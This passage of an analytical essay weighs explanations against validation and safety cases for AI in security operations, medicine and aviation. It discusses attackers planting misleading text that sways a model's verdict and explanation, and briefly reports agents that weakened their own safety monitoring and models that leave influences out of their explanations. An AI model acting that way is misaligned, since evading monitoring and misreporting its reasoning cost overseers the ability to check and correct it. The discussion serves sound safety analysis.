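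The study is small, with 96 judgements per style, and it cannot show whether written reasons are better than none, because every participant always had some kind of explanation. Its counterfactuals also came from a more dependable source than most assistants would have, because the recommendations followed a fixed template. In the industrial study, when GPT-4o was asked to suggest a change that would reverse its own decision, it was right less than a quarter of the time. A security assistant should therefore test each counterfactual on the model before displaying it.

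In the university security centre, Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that collects evidence and drafts a report, and let experienced analysts use it on live alerts for four months. Whenever the assistant looked something up, separate software took a screenshot of the page, so the analyst could check the report against the source instead of relying on the model's description of it. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it, and the researchers believe the main reason was that it was easy to check.

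Reuse of the assistant does not measure its accuracy, and analysts chose when to use it. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, but the researchers calculated this from the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. The screenshots help only with evidence that the assistant looked for, so they cannot point analysts to a log it never opened.

Analysts tend not to use explanations that do not fit into their work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not make them more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists poor integration with analysts' other tools among the most persistent obstacles, along with formats that do not match security concepts.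 Language models can put technical results into familiar terms, but this can hide where an explanation comes from. In Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues' *AnomalyExplainerBot* (2025), a small model finds unusual log entries and GPT-4o turns data about that model's attention into a readable report. Users found the chatbot easy to use, but that does not show that its reports correctly describe the small model's decisions.

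### When an attacker may have written the evidence

Thurner and colleagues left deliberate attacks on the model off the list of risks they gave practitioners, but the practitioners kept raising such attacks. An attacker who can influence a model's input may influence both its verdict and the explanation for it.

Most checks on explanations do not guard against an attacker who puts a misleading phrase in an email. An analyst can confirm that a cited phrase appears in the email without learning whether it is true. If removing the phrase changes the verdict, the phrase mattered, but that may be exactly what the attacker intended. The explanation could therefore be completely faithful and the verdict still wrong. A faithful explanation would at least direct the analyst to the misleading phrase, whereas an unfaithful one might leave it out. In Gema and colleagues' tests, models left out an influence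 more often when it came through a software tool.

Even an innocent mistake in the text can mislead both a model and its reviewer. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an outdated comment in a program misdescribed a function. A model relied on the comment instead of reading the function, so it reported a real type of vulnerability in the wrong place. The language model that reviewed its explanation relied on the comment too. Review by a second model is much less useful when both models read the same misleading text.

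The studies of explanation quality mostly used material not written to deceive a model. Anand and colleagues state that their tests include no such attacks. Their high scores may therefore not hold against an attacker who expects a language model to read the logs.

An assistant can make such evidence easier to judge by labelling each item with its source and who could have changed it. In the earlier example of a suspicious login, the device supplied its own name, so an attacker could have copied a familiar one. A travel booking in the company's records would be harder to fake. With these labels, the analyst would know that the device name needed independent confirmation. The software that collected the evidence should supply the labels, because the model might repeat a false claim about where the evidence came from.

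After a missed attack, investigators will also want to know why the assistant dismissed the alert. Full access does not guarantee an answer. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. If the security team has kept records like those EASA wants in aviation, it can still rerun the case without the device name. European law mostly leaves security tools outside its high-risk rules, so a company that wants these records will usually have to ask for them in its contract with the supplier.

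## Can a system be shown safe enough without a faithful explanation?

A security team may never learn why its assistant dismissed an alert, but it can measure how often the assistant dismisses real attacks. Medical AI researchers have long disagreed about whether such measurements can replace an explanation, starting with risk scores and image classifiers. Some would avoid the problem by using only models that people can read. Others would rely on testing, as medicine does with drugs that nobody fully understands.

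### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models, which developers keep simple or structured enough for people to follow. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. A separate explanation of a black box can never match it completely, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

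One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

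The two had similar error rates on data from a Florida county. The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, but she says this mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age. A referral letter has no such features until a person or a program extracts them, and details such as the doctor's doubts may get lost. Extraction can work well, as it did when her team used data that included free-text repair tickets to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, and simple models were the most accurate predictors. But the team had to refine the features over several rounds for that one task, while a language model can read a new kind of document immediately.

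How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on the task, and the loss is probably greater for free text. It can be substantial even for short, structured messages. On one of Kong and colleagues' industrial datasets, logistic regression missed far more critical messages than GPT-4o did.

A less accurate model can still be safer if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose a readable model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a language model in 60. If doctors catch 60% of the readable model's errors but only 20% of the language model's, 40 errors from the readable model reach patients, compared with 48 from the language model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* similarly argues that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. These catch rates are invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

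Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal, that companies report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, would be easier to apply to language models. For example, the maker of a triage assistant would have to publish how accurately a short list of rules triaged the same patients, and hospitals could judge whether the assistant's extra accuracy justified giving up a readable model.

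### Relying on validation

Other researchers share Rudin's doubts about explanations but would keep the black boxes. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, the three accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but not judge a single decision. Users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition.

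*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues for basing trust on validation and impact studies rather than explanations. Validation compares a model's answers with the correct ones for patients outside its training data. An impact study tests whether decisions improve when people use the model. The trials with lay people and medical students support this position because explanations made both groups more likely to accept wrong advice.

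Validation has worked for at least one black box. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a prospective trial in a real clinical workflow. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. But IDx-DR performs one narrow task, whereas a chatbot can be asked anything about insulin, diet or symptoms.

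For language models, much of this evidence does not exist yet. In a search that was not exhaustive, Kishore and Navaneethan found no randomised evaluation of foundation models (large, adaptable models, including language models) in diabetes care up to December 2025. They found one registered trial of a language-model tool for managing diabetes, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, but it had not started recruiting by August 2026. Exam results cannot replace this evidence, because a model that scores 86.5% on MedQA may still give a particular patient bad advice about reducing a drug.

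Cinà and colleagues want thorough validation in every case, but argue that explanations are also useful because they can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, often exclude typical patients and can quickly become outdated.

Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some of the images, which identified the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word could help predict disease. This shortcut might have improved the network's results in validation at the same hospital. Even an imperfect explanation could have made a developer suspicious, and the developer could then have removed the word and repeated the test, which a doctor with one X-ray and a few minutes could not do.

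### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Defenders of black-box AI argue that medicine should ask whether a system works before asking why, as it has done with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that removing the extra tissue did not have this effect.

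Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because a user has to understand how they can fail. They also regard ignorance of how a drug works as a problem to solve rather than a reason to accept the same ignorance about other tools.

The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard. Doctors accept lithium without an explanation of how it works because it has been tested in trials, its composition is stable, and patients are monitored regularly. The monitoring includes blood tests, because the difference between a helpful dose and a toxic one is small. A supplier can replace a language model overnight, so its stability can't be assumed. A model with trial evidence, a stable version and regular monitoring would have a good claim to similar treatment, but the example of lithium does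 not justify accepting a model that has none of them.

### Do doctors know their own reasons?

Another defence of black boxes is that people also give false reasons for their decisions. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which includes an experiment that resembles a hint test. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, in this case Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of the students could remember them.

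In another experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers' decision process but was not part of it, so failing to notice it doesn't prove that people cannot observe how they decide. That distinction does little to protect a patient whose treatment depends on a cause the doctor doesn't notice.

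People report what drove their decisions more accurately when they can see the relevant factors. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then state how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. People also described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices did.

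Doctors can have this kind of insight too. *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* found that general practitioners had a good understanding of their own strategies for prescribing cholesterol drugs. But one in four took no account of coronary heart disease, even though the guidelines recommended the drugs for every patient who had it. Because these doctors could describe what they did, a colleague could have found the mistake by asking them.

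Doctors may describe the main clinical factors in a decision well and still miss a subtle influence. No doctor can give a complete account, so it would be unfair to demand one from a model. However, a model's hidden error can affect more patients than a doctor's blind spot, because it can recur in every hospital that uses the model. Hospitals also require exams, supervised training and audits rather than relying on doctors' accounts of their own thinking, so the comparison with doctors supports testing models more than it supports trusting their explanations.

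### What can 3,000 cases show?

Suppose a hospital tests its antibiotic software on 3,000 patients and finds no harmful suggestions. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each case has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

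For 3,000 cases without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 cases would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about one in 630.

Whether one in 1,000 is safe enough depends on the alternative. If doctors without the software make a harmful choice once in 200 cases, the result is reassuring. But a service that handles 1,000 patients a day could have this test result and still harm one patient every day.

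The bound also depends on the quality of the test. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful suggestions, the bound doubles to one in 500. The cases must be independent, so running 300 patients' records ten times each does not count as 3,000 cases. A low overall figure can hide a subgroup at higher risk, much as an average NSG can hide the worst explanations. If only 150 of the patients were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 3/150, or 2%.

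### One failure in a billion flight hours

Testing alone would take far too long to show that a system meets aviation's strictest safety targets. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours, a developer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer running day and night, or about 34 years on 10,000 computers.

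In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours. With 10,000 copies of the software under test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also examined a possible shortcut, in which developers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

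Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second, but a maintenance assistant might receive one question a day and answer it in moments. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet their target after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. However, this would require more than 400 million test cases with known correct answers, and no airline has documented that many faults.

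Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Developers of conventional aircraft software get around this limit partly by tracing requirements to code. A language model has no such trace, so validation alone cannot justify using it where a single error could destroy an aircraft.

### When the patients or the model change

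Even the clinical figure of one in 1,000 applies only to the version the hospital tested and to similar patients. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test patients were taking a certain new drug. The bound on the failure rate for patients taking that drug is only about 10%. If 20% of patients later take it, failures in this group alone could affect up to 2% of all patients. That is 20 times the original bound, even though the model has not changed and the test was sound.

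Test results for one version of a model are weak evidence about an updated version. Kishore and Navaneethan warn that suppliers may update models without notice, in which case the hospital doesn't know that its evidence is out of date. A contract can require notice, and the hospital can rerun the 3,000 cases with little extra work because it already has the answers. But if developers see the results and keep adjusting the model until it passes, the cases gradually stop being a fair test. The hospital therefore needs some new cases for each version.

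### What can stand in for an explanation?

A hospital or an airline can add other safeguards to validation. Each of them covers some failures and leaves others:

| Safeguard | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | Questions or patients outside the tested range | Errors within the range, and unapproved uses |
| Independent checking of outputs | Answers that a second person or program recognises as wrong | Errors that the checker shares or is talked into |
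| Cited sources that the reader can open | Invented or misquoted evidence | Evidence left out, and influences that are not in the sources |
| Verified rules that take the final decision | Every output that the rules forbid | Wrong choices that the rules allow, and false facts given to the rules |
| Monitoring after release | Rising failure rates and new kinds of failure | Failures nobody notices, and harm done before the alarm |
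| A structured safety case | Missing evidence and unstated assumptions | Assumptions that everyone involved wrongly shares |

Restricting a system's use makes validation more informative because the test has fewer kinds of cases to cover. Testing on three thousand cases provides much more evidence about software for bladder infections in adult women than about software for every infection in every patient. The restriction has to be built into the software as well as written in the instructions, because busy staff may paste in other cases if the software accepts them.

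Independent checking reduces the failure rate only to the extent that the checker's errors differ from the model's. If two models each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same case once in a million. But if one in ten of the first model's failures also misleads the second, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli show that developers cannot assume that even programs written by separate teams fail independently, and testing cannot confirm it at the reliability levels aviation needs. Language models trained on similar text are even less likely to fail independently. EASA's proposal to waive tool qualification when staff fully verify the outputs also depends on the staff's errors differing from the model's.

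Rules that can overrule the model offer the strongest protection. For example, a language model can suggest a drug, and a small conventional program can then reject anything outside the guideline, above the maximum dose or on the patient's allergy list. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that this program follows its specification. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if the system is designed for them. The program therefore has to be small and separate from the model.

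This arrangement may also avoid the billion-hour problem. If the rules block every catastrophic output, the model's failures make it less useful but don't cause a catastrophe. However, it is difficult to define every catastrophic output in advance. The program should take allergies directly from the structured record, because if the model misreads them, the rules could approve a dangerous drug.

Monitoring reveals problems slowly when failures are rare. Suppose the software handles 1,000 patients a day, fails once in 1,000 cases, and staff report a tenth of the failures. The hospital will receive about three reports a month. If an update triples the failure rate, it will receive about nine, which is enough to raise concern, but by then about 90 patients will have received harmful suggestions. Regular expert review of a random sample would find some of the failures that staff missed.

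Safeguards need testing too. Kishore and Navaneethan reviewed the measures developers use against invented insulin advice, such as retrieving documents and refusing risky questions. They found only partial evidence that these measures work, all of it from retrospective studies.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the antibiotic software, the overall claim might be that it leads to no more harmful prescriptions than doctors make without it, when they use it for adult women with simple bladder infections. Part of the argument could look like this:

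| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful suggestions are rare | No failures in 3,000 cases | A model update, or different patients |
| Dangerous drugs and doses never reach the doctor | Proofs and tests of the rule program | An allergy missing from the record |
| Doctors reject most of the remaining errors | A trial that includes wrong suggestions | Explanations that make errors convincing |
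| The hospital would notice a rise in errors | Monthly expert review of a random sample | A sample too small to show the rise |

None of these claims requires anyone to know why the model preferred nitrofurantoin for a particular patient. The third is about what doctors do, which a trial can measure whether or not the explanations are faithful. If the trial shows that explanations make doctors accept more errors, the developer can strengthen the safety case by removing the explanations.

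The developer would need faithful explanations if the safety argument relied on them, for example by claiming that doctors can tell from the stated reasons whether a colleague's remark influenced the model. Average faithfulness scores would be weak support for that claim, and a developer without better evidence must drop the claim and find another safeguard.

A safety case, like a model's explanation, can be convincing and wrong. The developer usually writes it and wants approval, so the assessor should be independent and look for evidence against each claim. The evidence a safety case needs is also scarce outside medicine. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AviationLMM* that complete aviation systems that combine uncertainty estimates, traceable evidence and auditable explanations remain rare.

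A hospital cannot use even a sound safety case to tell a patient why the software treated her differently from someone else. The safety case may show that harmful suggestions are rare, but she could have received one. If she has a legal right to know how the software used her data, the hospital still has to explain her case.
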